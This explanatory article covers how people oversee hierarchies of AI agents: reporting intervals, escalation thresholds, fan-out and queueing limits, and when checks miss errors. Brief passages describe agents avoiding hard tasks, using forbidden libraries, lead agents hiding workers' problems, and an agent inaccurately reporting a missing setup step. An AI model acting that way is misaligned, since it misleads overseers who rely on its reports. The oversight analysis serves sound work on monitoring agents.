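# Reporting intervals and intervention thresholds in hierarchies of AI agents

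## What does it mean to oversee a hierarchy of AI agents?

An AI agent is a computer system, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, whereas an agent repairing a website reads the code, changes it, runs the tests, looks at what failed and tries again. Ian Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, contrasts agents with ordinary software: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". Programmers can inspect an ordinary program before it runs because its response to each situation is already written down. An agent decides what to do as it goes, so there is much less to inspect beforehand, and somebody has to monitor its work as it happens.

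Large jobs go to several agents at once, often arranged in a tree. The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which one agent at the top splits the goal into parts and hands them to agents in the middle, which split them again for the agents at the bottom. Results travel back up the same way. The top agent is the orchestrating agent, the middle agents are lead agents, and the bottom agents, which run commands and send messages, are worker agents. The supervisor is the person responsible for all of them.

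Common programming tools already work like this. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, lists Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among products whose main agent can hand tasks to subagents. Each subagent has its own short list of permitted tools and its own context window, the text a model can consider at one time. Claude Code lets subagents start their own subagents, down to five levels below the main agent, according to release notes quoted in rickhigh's *Claude Code and Agent SDK Subagents*.

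Suppose an online shop is moving its order records from an old database to a new one. One employee supervises the job and assigns it to an orchestrating agent. That agent divides the work among four lead agents, each of which directs five worker agents, making twenty-five agents in all. The first lead agent's team copies the old records. The second team changes the programs that read and write orders, such as the checkout and the warehouse system. The third compares the copy with the original, and the fourth prepares the switch to the new database and a way to reverse it if it fails. The shop stays open, so new orders keep arriving during the move. Most mistakes are easy to repair, but a few, such as deleting a table that has no backup, are permanent.

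### A working example: Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has described a real hierarchy of agents. It set agents to write a web browser from scratch, and at first gave them all equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes.

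*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, February 2026) reports that the design that worked was a tree. A root planner is responsible for all of the user's instructions and writes no code. When the job is too big for it, it starts subplanners, each of which is responsible for one part and can start subplanners of its own. In the terms used above, the root planner is the orchestrating agent and the subplanners are lead agents. Workers take single tasks, each on its own copy of the code. When a worker finishes, it writes one handoff to the planner that set the task, covering what it did, its concerns, its findings and any departures from the plan. The system ran for a week, and nobody at Cursor needed to intervene once it had started. It peaked at about 1,000 saved code changes an hour and made ten million tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a file or running a command.

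Nobody outside Cursor was going to use the browser, and the company deliberately let through a small, steady rate of errors because it expected other agents to fix them soon. A shop can't treat its customers' orders that way. In July 2026, Cursor's newer system rebuilt the database engine SQLite from its 835-page manual. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every configuration of the system eventually passed the whole test suite. That result is impressive, but here too a mistake only wasted computing time. In everyday use, people have supervised their agents much more closely. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 percent of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human intervened.

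### What a supervisor can see and do

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines oversight as maintaining visibility over agents' activity so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene. The seeing is harder than it sounds, even with perfect records. Lin's team logged every message, action and command output with the time at which it occurred. But ten million tool calls in a week is sixteen or seventeen every second, and a person who gave each of them one second would need 116 days without sleep. (How many agents one person can actually follow is a separate matter, and the number is small.)

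So the supervisor mostly sees what the agents pass up, which is short by design. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent in Claude Code works in its own context and "returns only the summary", to keep search results and logs out of the main conversation. In the shop, a worker's summary goes to its lead agent, the lead agent summarises five of those for the orchestrating agent, and the supervisor reads a summary of that.

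The supervisor has more freedom when intervening. An intervention is any act by which the supervisor changes, pauses, stops or reverses what agents are doing, and it can start below the top of the tree. Claude Code also has "agent teams", in which several sessions work under a team lead. Anthropic notes that the user can talk to any member without going through the lead, so a supervisor who distrusts a summary can question the worker whose work it describes.

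The supervisor can also decide beforehand what the agents are able to do. Foster distinguishes capability from authority, since an agent may be able to delete a database without having permission to do so for the current job. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that when an agent creates other agents, it should generally give them only some of its own permissions. For the shop, this might mean that only the fourth team can redirect live orders and no agent can delete the old database.

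*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that having the supervisor approve every action would defeat the purpose of delegating. Twenty workers that wait for one person's approval at each step can work only as fast as that person approves. If the supervisor looks only at overall patterns, some harms will become visible only after they have happened. Baum and colleagues start from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's list of what a supervisor of automated machinery does: plan the task, teach the machine the plan, monitor it, intervene, and learn for next time. The more the machine does alone, the less monitoring can achieve, and the more oversight depends on what the supervisor decides before the work starts and learns after it ends.

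### Three settings

Much of what the supervisor settles in advance comes down to three things.

The reporting interval is the time between two scheduled reports from an agent to the level above it. The shop's supervisor might ask the orchestrating agent for a report every four hours.

An agent may act without asking only within set limits. An event outside those limits is an exception, and a threshold is the value of some measure, such as cost, risk or uncertainty, at which an event counts as an exception. For example, a worker might be allowed to correct up to fifty damaged records by itself. If it finds more, it has to escalate, which means passing the decision or a warning to a higher level.

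A statement of intent is a short account of a task's purpose, intended end state and limits, written so that subordinates can make decisions without asking. The shop's statement could read: "Every paid order must be readable in the new database before we switch off the old one, because the accountants and the refunds desk rely on them. Customers must be able to order throughout. We can accept a delay to the move, but not the loss of any order."

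To some extent a supervisor can trade one of these settings for another. Suppose a worker finds orders from customers who have since deleted their accounts. The instruction "copy all orders with their customers" doesn't specify whether to copy these orders, skip them or ask. But the worker knows from the statement of intent that the accountants need every paid order, so it copies them. To use invented figures, if each of the twenty workers met one doubtful case an hour and referred it to the supervisor, the supervisor would get twenty questions an hour. If the statement of intent settled nine cases in ten, the supervisor would get two.

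An agent that is unsure what is intended may also guess instead of asking, and any resulting error then goes unreported. Something similar happened at Cursor, where Lin's agents were told to build the browser from scratch but used ready-made software libraries that they could have written themselves. Lin attributed this to an oversight in the instructions, and a later run with an explicit list of forbidden libraries corrected it. The Decoder reports that after the SQLite project, Cursor said the main constraint on the experiment was describing the intent accurately.

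Good triggers, in turn, allow less frequent reports. If the supervisor relies only on a report every four hours, a fault that begins just after one report can run for almost four hours before the supervisor learns of it. If the third team also counts the orders in both databases every minute and escalates when the totals differ by more than ten, the supervisor learns of missing orders within minutes, whatever the reporting interval. Two reports a day may then be enough.

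But that holds only for faults that somebody foresaw. If the workers copy every order but write all the delivery dates in the wrong format, the totals agree and the trigger never fires. A scheduled report that includes a few sample records is then one of the few remaining chances to notice the error. It would therefore be a mistake to lengthen the reporting interval just because no trigger has fired.

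The supervisor also cannot make up for a vague statement of intent by setting every threshold low. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, warns that people review worse when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Its design lets routine work proceed inside a declared "envelope" and sends an agent's requests for help to the orchestrating agent, which decides whether a person needs to see them. The person is interrupted less often but has to rely on one agent's judgment about what they should hear. Foster describes the tradeoff as the disruption of interrupting someone against the risk of letting the agent carry on.

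Two older traditions have long dealt with these choices. One is management by exception, usually credited to the American engineer Frederick W. Taylor and his *Shop Management* (1903). It mostly concerns thresholds, with subordinates handling everything within agreed norms and referring only significant deviations to their superiors.

Mission command developed in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, when commanders were miles apart and orders travelled on horseback. Commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave the method to them. NATO doctrine still endorses this approach, which focuses mainly on the statement of intent.

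Both traditions assume human subordinates, and Baum and colleagues point out that AI agents differ from them. An employee picks up an organisation's values through training and years of contact with colleagues, and a manager who suspects a misunderstanding can talk it over. An AI agent has no such professional upbringing, and a conversation may not change how it is disposed to act. Its written instructions therefore have to include what a human colleague would already know.

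Written instructions also have to reach the subagent. Anthropic notes that two of Claude Code's built-in subagents start without the project's standing instruction files, to keep research fast and cheap. That is reasonable for looking things up, but a supervisor who put the limits of the task in those files could wrongly assume that the subagents had received them.

### Meaningful human control

A shop could have all three settings in place and a supervisor at the screen, and still have nobody meaningfully in control. The most influential attempt to explain what is missing comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out two necessary conditions for it.

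They call the first "tracking". A system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, however many levels of software or machinery lie between the person and the effect. If the reasons or facts were different, the system would have to behave differently. Good results alone are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies in its test pictures, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

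Suppose the shop's supervisor learns on Tuesday that, because of a lawsuit, the shop must keep its cancelled orders too. The tracking condition is met only if the twenty workers then treat cancelled orders differently. If the lead agents are still working through Monday's task list, the workers won't change what they do, and the condition fails even if the records are moving smoothly.

Tracking can also fail when each action looks fine on its own. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's calendar and declines meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, it mostly turns down students, whose requests tend to come at short notice. The research leader cares a great deal about mentoring and would have objected, but no individual refusal revealed the problem.

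The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this condition to ensure that someone in the chain is able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify who is responsible afterwards.

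A person's mere presence satisfies neither condition. Someone "in the loop" may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters, or may have too little information to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They may also have full formal authority but misunderstand what the system can do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* adds that a person's presence guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a matter of degree, which depends on whether the person understands the situation, can predict the system, has time to intervene and has a manageable workload.

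On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a person can have control without being close to the action or deciding each step, so a supervisor of twenty-five agents who reads two reports a day could in principle have it. They leave how reliably the system must respond, and to whose reasons, to be settled case by case. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee a good outcome, because a system can faithfully track bad reasons.

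Tracing is perhaps the easier condition to lose without noticing, because the understanding it requires can be split between two people. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's military example, the programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine. The same could just as easily happen in the shop. The engineer who configured the agents knows that workers sometimes skip damaged records, but assumes that the supervisor checks. The supervisor expects to answer for any lost order, but believes that the agents never skip a record.

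## How many agents can one person follow?

Agents take up a supervisor's attention by producing text that somebody ought to read and by stopping to ask for things. Anthropic has measured both among its own staff. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees were directing worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

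*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, puts the ratio in the research organisation at 19 to 1 and explains how Wilmers and colleagues calculated it. They added up the hours of all subagents, so a lead agent with five busy subagents can log six hours of work in one hour. They excluded waits of more than thirty minutes and assumed that each employee works forty hours a week. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* that the six-to-one figure also excludes agents that run entirely by themselves.

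### More text than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

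The estimate counts 0.75 words for each token (the word fragments that language models produce) and assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which is about how fast people read ordinary prose. At that speed, 424 hours of reading covers about 6.4 million words, and an engineer who did nothing but read for forty hours would get through less than a tenth of them. Both assumptions are crude. Checking code for mistakes is slower than reading prose, but much of what an agent writes is intermediate work that nobody needs to read if they can test the result.

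Reading time is also a poor measure of oversight. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants said they prioritized finishing the task over understanding when short of time, and stayed active in an exchange without thinking about its content.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that Claude sessions spent 80% of their time waiting for a person. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether this matters to the business. It may not matter much, because an idle agent costs little, and a person who rushes to keep twenty agents busy may not check any of them properly.

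Employees have responded by spending more effort on managing agents, including writing instructions, building dashboards and getting agents to review one another. The study calls this "meta-work". Its share of employees' Claude sessions rose from about 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and Hochstein gives 29% for the infrastructure group. These percentages come from an automatic classifier applied to 2,000 one-line chat summaries, and they measure shares of sessions, not working hours.

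All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which makes the agents and tripled in size within a year. One employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything, which probably inflates the volume of text. Anthropic released only aggregate figures, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Three of the same researchers later did 66 interviews at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). This sample is wider, but the companies are all Claude customers, and interviews are a weak way to tell whether 424 hours is typical.

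### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers worked on a similar problem more than twenty years ago. They call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it going again. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time.)

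The derivation is short. In each cycle, a machine runs alone for the neglect time and then occupies the person for the interaction time. The share of the person's attention that it needs is therefore

interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

If all the machines are alike, the person has no attention left once their number multiplied by this share equals one. Hence

number of machines = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

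The extra one is the machine that the person is dealing with while the others run.

In the database example, suppose a worker can copy records for thirty minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes five minutes. The supervisor can then handle 30/5 + 1 = 7 workers. To handle all twenty directly, the supervisor would need workers that run for 95 minutes without help, or would have to cut the time it spends on each request for help to about 95 seconds.

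Neglect time is easy to overestimate. The simplest robot in Olsen and Goodrich's examples stops when it hits an obstacle, so anyone can see that it needs help, but another speeds towards its target and into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent might quickly copy thousands of orders with the wrong delivery dates. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how long simulated robots could run alone. The times were much longer than in actual use, because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early, or gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. They switched to measuring how long each robot made progress between commands, and a supervisor of AI agents could do the same from the logs.

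Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A supervisor can sometimes lengthen neglect time by giving better instructions, but writing them takes attention too. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts orders in formal logic and then runs unaided for a long time. Writing the logic could take so long that the operator gains nothing. Anthropic's meta-work takes up attention in the same way. In the shop, though, clearer instructions could be worth the time. If an hour spent on them doubled the workers' neglect time to an hour, the supervisor would save about half an hour per worker in an eight-hour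 day. With two workers, the supervisor would recover the hour the same day.

### Queues and lost context

The formula assumes that agents ask for help one at a time, just as the supervisor becomes free. In practice, three may ask for help at once, and then none for twenty minutes.

The standard queueing model of one mechanic looking after several machines can estimate the effect. The model assumes that running times and contact times vary randomly around their averages, following exponential distributions, and that a stopped agent does nothing until the supervisor has helped it. With seven agents, the probability that k of them are stopped is proportional to 7 × 6 × … (k factors) × (5/30)^k. The supervisor is then busy 81% of the time, and a stopped agent waits eight minutes on average before the supervisor starts helping it. About 4.9 agents are working at any moment, compared with six under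 the perfect schedule.

The supervisor also has to remember what each agent was doing. Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what to do, and giving the command. They expect the first two steps to take longer as the number of robots grows, and suspect that understanding the situation limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* likewise warns that people who have only been monitoring a system need time to reconstruct its state before they can intervene.

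If recovering the context adds three minutes to each five-minute contact, the fan-out formula gives 4.75 agents instead of seven. The table adds the effect of queues.

| Agents | Working at any moment, 5-minute contacts | Average wait | Working at any moment, 8-minute contacts | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 4 min | 3.1 | 11 min |
| 7 | 4.9 | 8 min | 3.6 | 21 min |
| 20 | 6.0 | 65 min | 3.8 | 122 min |

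If each contact takes eight minutes, going from five agents to seven doubles the wait and raises the average number working at once by only half an agent. A supervisor dealing directly with all twenty workers would keep fewer than four of them working at a time, and each would wait two hours for every half-hour of work. Urgent warnings would wait just as long unless they were handled first.

Following many agents requires knowing which of their requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer complained that agents ask for trivial help with the same urgency as they report serious problems: "I need my juice box opened and it's an emergency". Some employees have built an agent to triage other agents' requests.

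Even honest labels wouldn't settle the order. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one intermittently available person. Each agent can ask its question, search old records for the answer, or do work that doesn't depend on it, and it can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. They proved that no rule that treats each task separately is always optimal, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases of three or four tasks, it cut costs by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

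That makes the table somewhat pessimistic, since a worker with a question about delivery dates could copy the other columns while it waits. But the model assumes that every answer is correct and that the probability that a search will succeed is known. Real agents would have to estimate that probability, and some would do it badly.

### People take on too many

Experiments with simulated robots have found limits close to those the formula gives. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people directed teams of two, four, six and eight robots through an unknown building. Participants had eight minutes to collect up to 22 objects, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with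 team size. Overall scores were highest with four to six robots.

The people with eight robots could have left two idle and scored as well as they did with six, but only three of the sixteen did so. Most sent too many robots into the building and spent the last minute trying to get them out. Software could help by telling people where to look, but after a second experiment Crandall and colleagues concluded that its recommendations should inform the operator's choice rather than replace it.

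The shop's supervisor might not notice the overload either. These operators could see their score fall, but a supervisor who approves agents' work too quickly may see nothing wrong for weeks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "oversight saturation", where agents produce more than people can review and reviews gradually become a formality, perhaps long before anything visibly fails. The length of the queue is a better warning sign than the supervisor's feeling of keeping up, unless the supervisor is shortening it by approving requests without properly checking them.

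### What a middle layer changes

Lead agents can increase the number of agents one person can follow. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies of people controlling several unmanned vehicles. In one, operators managed up to twelve cruise missiles because the missiles handled their own flight and navigation, leaving the operators only the mission to manage. For combat drones on a demanding mission, the estimate was five. These figures are hard to compare because the tasks and automation differed, but people could generally control more vehicles when machines did more of the lower-level work.

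Suppose the shop's supervisor deals only with the four lead agents. They answer the workers' routine questions, so each can run for two hours between contacts, but a contact now takes ten minutes because the supervisor has to take in the work of a whole team. The formula gives 120/10 + 1 = 13 lead agents, far more than the four in the shop. Together, they take up about 30% of the supervisor's time. Under the same queueing assumptions as before, a lead agent waits less than three minutes on average. (Adding an orchestrating agent above the four would reduce the contacts further.)

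But nobody has measured those two hours, and they depend on the lead agents noticing when a worker goes wrong. If a worker can't read some delivery dates and its lead agent tells it to leave them blank, the copying continues and the supervisor may never hear about the missing dates. The supervisor can't easily tell a lead agent that solves problems well from one that hides them. Cummings and colleagues warn that more automation can leave operators complacent and less aware of the situation. They also note that in a hierarchy of control, failure at the lower levels makes the higher levels fail too.

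Reports can also lose information at each level, and the supervisor can't confirm even an accurate summary by reading another one from the same agent. The supervisor should therefore spend part of the time saved by the middle layer checking the workers directly. If the supervisor also spends eight minutes at each contact reviewing the records of one randomly chosen worker, the four lead agents take up about 52% of the supervisor's time instead of 30%, which is manageable for the shop. With eight lead agents, the same routine would take slightly more time than the supervisor has, and the supervisor would probably drop the direct checks first.

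## How often should agents report?

Reading reports takes time, but a mistake can spread until someone reads one. Factories face the same tradeoff when they decide how often to inspect what they make. Ho (2023) writes in *Shewhart control chart* that the interval between inspections depends on factors including the cost of an inspection, the stability of the process and the losses from running it while something is wrong. Ho adds that in practice people choose the interval arbitrarily. A supervisor of AI agents can choose a better interval with a short calculation.

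### The inspection formula

Suppose that the supervisor checks a worker every T hours and that each check costs c. Checking then costs c/T per hour. Problems start at random, λ times per hour on average, and each one costs L per hour until a check finds it. Since a problem is equally likely to start at any moment between two checks, it runs for T/2 hours on average and costs LT/2. The total cost per hour is

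c/T + λLT/2.

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λL/2, to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

best T = √(2c/(λL)).

Suppose that in the shop a check takes 10 minutes, each worker runs into a problem once every 50 hours on average (λ = 0.02 per hour), and an undetected problem wastes 60 minutes of work per hour. The best interval is then √(20/1.2), or about 4.1 hours. Each worker needs about 2.4 minutes of checking per hour, so twenty workers need about 49 minutes. That leaves the supervisor about 11 minutes an hour for everything else, including the agents' questions.

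Doubling or halving the best interval increases the total of checking time and lost work by only 25%, so a rough guess at λ is good enough. A supervisor who can't spare 49 minutes an hour could check every eight hours instead, which takes about 24 minutes an hour but doubles the expected loss from undetected problems, from 49 minutes of work per hour to 98.

That may be worthwhile, because the example treats a wasted minute of an agent's time as equal to a minute of the supervisor's. If the agent's minute is worth a tenth as much, L falls to 6 and the best interval rises to almost 13 hours. But if every hour of bad copying creates four hours of repair work for the shop's staff, L is 240 and the best interval is about two hours.

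The calculation should also include false alarms, since more frequent checks produce more of them. If one check in twenty raises a false alarm that takes an hour to investigate, a check takes an average of 13 minutes, and the best interval rises to 4.7 hours.

Workers need more checking on some tasks than on others. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test on 300 programming tasks. Without monitoring, a coding agent had solved 145 of them and failed 155. The researchers then had the agent's work inspected every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the tasks it had failed, frequent inspection raised the share solved by 9.68 percentage points, or about 15 tasks. On the tasks it had solved, infrequent inspection kept the success rate above 88% and cut the extra computing needed for monitoring by about a third. The researchers sorted the tasks by results they already knew, but a supervisor would have to tell the two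 kinds apart while the work was still going on.

An early mistake might be a sign that an agent is more likely to make another. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a script in the wrong place after an earlier search had found the right one, and later reported that a setup step was missing after inspecting code that contained it. If one error meant that a worker was four times as likely to go wrong again, the formula would halve its reporting interval to about two hours. The shop would need records of its own agents' errors to know whether they cluster like this.

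### Missed problems and sudden harm

The formula assumes that every check finds whatever is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors. If each check had only a 50% chance of finding a problem, problems would run for an average of 1.5 intervals instead of 0.5. The best interval would fall to 2.4 hours, and one supervisor could not check twenty workers that often because the checks would take 85 minutes of every hour.

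Even this assumes that a second check has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. A supervisor that compared only order totals would miss wrong delivery dates however often it repeated the check.

The formula also assumes that losses grow at a constant rate. They may accelerate, for example if other workers build on the bad records. Suppose a problem wastes 30 minutes of work if it lasts one hour, 120 minutes if it lasts two and 480 if it lasts four. The best interval is then 2.9 hours instead of 4.1.

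More frequent reports can't reduce the damage from a mistake whose harm is immediate and irreversible. If such mistakes happen μ times per hour and each does damage D, they add μD to the hourly cost regardless of T. For example, if at 10:00 a worker deletes a table that has no backup, a report at 10:01 can't save the table any more than a report at 14:00 can. It can only help the supervisor prevent the next deletion. To prevent the first one, the system has to deny the worker permission to delete or require approval beforehand.

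The shop could also keep every deleted table for 24 hours, so that a report every four hours would usually arrive in time to restore one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where the evidence shows that an intervention can still change the outcome. By that standard, the reporting interval must be shorter than the time available for repair.

Many tasks end before a four-hour report would be due. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) puts long agent tasks at around 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes, and warns that users who get no reminder often miss the chance to step in. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents in real time, which the study suggests was because they assigned small tasks and could rely on reviewing the finished output. In effect, the length of the task set the reporting interval.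 That is sensible when a bad result is easy to discard, but in a hierarchy the supervisor hands over one large job and the agents decide how to divide it, so a supervisor who wants small, reviewable tasks has to ask for them.

### Scheduled and triggered reports

The best time for a report also depends on what the supervisor could do with it. Sheridan's *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for deciding how long to wait before looking at a process again, assuming the supervisor readjusts the controls after each look. It uses what statisticians call preposterior analysis. Before looking, the supervisor considers what the sample might show, what they would do in each case, and how much better the result would be than if they had left the controls alone. If the expected gain is too small to justify the effort of looking, they should wait. On this reasoning, a report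 that could not change the supervisor's next instruction isn't worth reading, however accurate it is.

People don't follow such a rule well by instinct. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a fluctuating signal and penalized them for each sample they took and for the squared error of their predictions. Participants tended to avoid long intervals between samples even when a long interval was optimal. A supervisor who checks whenever it feels necessary may therefore check too often, and with twenty workers the wasted time adds up quickly.

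When agents report at fixed intervals, many reports arrive when nothing has changed. An agent can instead report when some measure moves by a set amount. *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (Bernhardsson and Åström, 1999) compares the two methods for a quantity that drifts at random and that a controller tries to keep at zero. With periodic sampling, the controller measures and corrects the quantity every h hours. With event-based sampling, it acts only when the quantity has drifted a distance d from zero, and then resets it to zero.

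They judged each method by the variance, here the average squared distance from zero. In suitable units, a quantity that starts at zero and drifts freely has variance t after t hours. If the controller resets it every h hours, the variance climbs from zero to h each time and averages h/2. Event-based sampling resets the quantity when it reaches a distance d from zero, which takes d² hours on average, and the variance averages d²/6. For a fair comparison, both methods should act equally often, so d² must equal h. Periodic resets then leave an average variance of h/2, three times the h/6 left by event-based sampling.

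The ratio rises to 3 + √3, or about 4.7, if the periodic controller spreads its corrections over the whole interval, as is conventional, instead of making instant resets. Such a controller would have to sample 4.7 times as often to match the accuracy of event-based sampling. The advantage was larger still for unstable systems with long intervals, in which deviations compound. A worker that builds on its own mistakes may behave similarly.

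Event-based sampling requires continuous monitoring of the quantity, but a program can do this instead of a person. Bernhardsson and Åström also analyzed a controller that measures at short intervals and acts only when the quantity is beyond the limit. If the quantity crosses the limit every four hours on average and a program measures it once a minute, their formula gives a variance only about 2% higher than with continuous monitoring. The shop's program that counts orders every minute is therefore almost as good as one that counts continuously, and it doesn't need the supervisor's attention until the totals diverge.

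These results concern a single number that the controller can measure exactly and correct at once. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, claim an advantage for event-triggered sampling only in "some simple systems". The supervisor still needs scheduled reports on anything that no trigger measures.

### When no report arrives

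If an agent reports only when something happens, its silence is ambiguous. All may be well, or the agent may have crashed, lost its connection, got stuck repeating the same command, or made a mistake that no trigger covers.

A supervisor learns little from a worker's silence. Suppose 1,000 workers run for four hours and 40 of them crash. At the rate of 0.02 problems per hour, about 8% of the other 960 run into a problem and report it. That leaves 883 healthy workers and 40 crashed ones that send nothing. Only about 4% of the silent workers have crashed, so the supervisor has little reason to investigate any one of them.

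Now suppose that every worker must report after four hours, whatever has happened, and that 1% of the reports from running workers get lost. The 40 crashed workers send no report, and about 10 reports from running workers go missing, so crashes account for about 80% of the missing reports. A missed scheduled report should therefore count as an exception, even if the agent has crossed no other threshold.

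Something other than the agent has to detect when its report is missing. A lead agent can do this for its workers, but if the lead agent crashes, its five workers may carry on with nobody reading what they send. An ordinary program with a timer is a safer way to monitor the lead agents and the orchestrating agent, provided it alerts the supervisor directly.

The shop can also discover a crash in less than four hours if each worker's software sends the timer a short automatic signal every minute, separate from the report that somebody reads. The signal should include evidence of progress, such as the number of orders copied since the last signal. A worker that has spent an hour retrying a failed command is still running, so a signal that confirmed only that it was running wouldn't reveal the problem.

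### Experiments on how often to prompt people

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested reporting intervals with people supervising simulated vehicles. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) varied how often software prompted the operator to consider a new plan. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues) describes the design. Each of 31 participants commanded a helicopter-type drone, a fixed-wing drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The vehicles searched for hidden, moving targets, tracked them, and destroyed hostile ones once the operator approved.

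The software divided the tasks among the vehicles and proposed new plans. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, a button turned green and a sound played to signal that a better plan was available. The operator could accept, modify or reject the plan, and could also replan without a prompt. After about half an hour of training, each participant completed three ten-minute sessions, one at each interval, in varying order.

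Rapid replanning could cause high workload and so worsen the whole system's performance. But only nine of the 31 participants kept to the schedule by following the prompts. The other 22 ignored the prompts some or all of the time and performed significantly worse. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, adds that the planner frustrated about 35% of participants, one of whom complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

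The detailed results cover only the nine participants who followed the prompts. They were busy 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which earlier studies found performance can drop, and their workload didn't differ significantly between the three intervals. They searched less of the area and found fewer targets at 30 seconds than at 120, but their results at 45 and 120 seconds didn't differ significantly. The evidence that the interval affected these nine is weak, however, because the overall tests across all three intervals found no significant effect on either measure.

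Cummings and colleagues also had one operator run 27 sessions and accept every plan unchanged. The nine participants, who altered about 30% of the plans, found up to 50% more targets than that operator, but were no better at destroying hostile targets, a task that followed fixed rules. In the shop, too, a supervisor is more likely to improve a decision about what to do with the orders of deleted customers than to improve a comparison of two totals.

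The nine may already have been better at the task or more willing to work with the software, so the study doesn't show that following the prompts made them better operators. The researchers identified the group afterwards from how people had behaved, and its members played more video games than average and had no military experience.

Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) let operators choose the interval in a follow-up study, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*. The 29 participants, aged 18 to 31, had all used the simulator before. Each completed three fifteen-minute sessions, which started with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. They could use a dial to change the interval to anything from one second to six minutes, or to turn the prompts off. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 sessions.

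| Starting interval | Operators who never changed it | Average interval over the session, median | Average interval over the session, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 45 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 93 seconds | 102 seconds |

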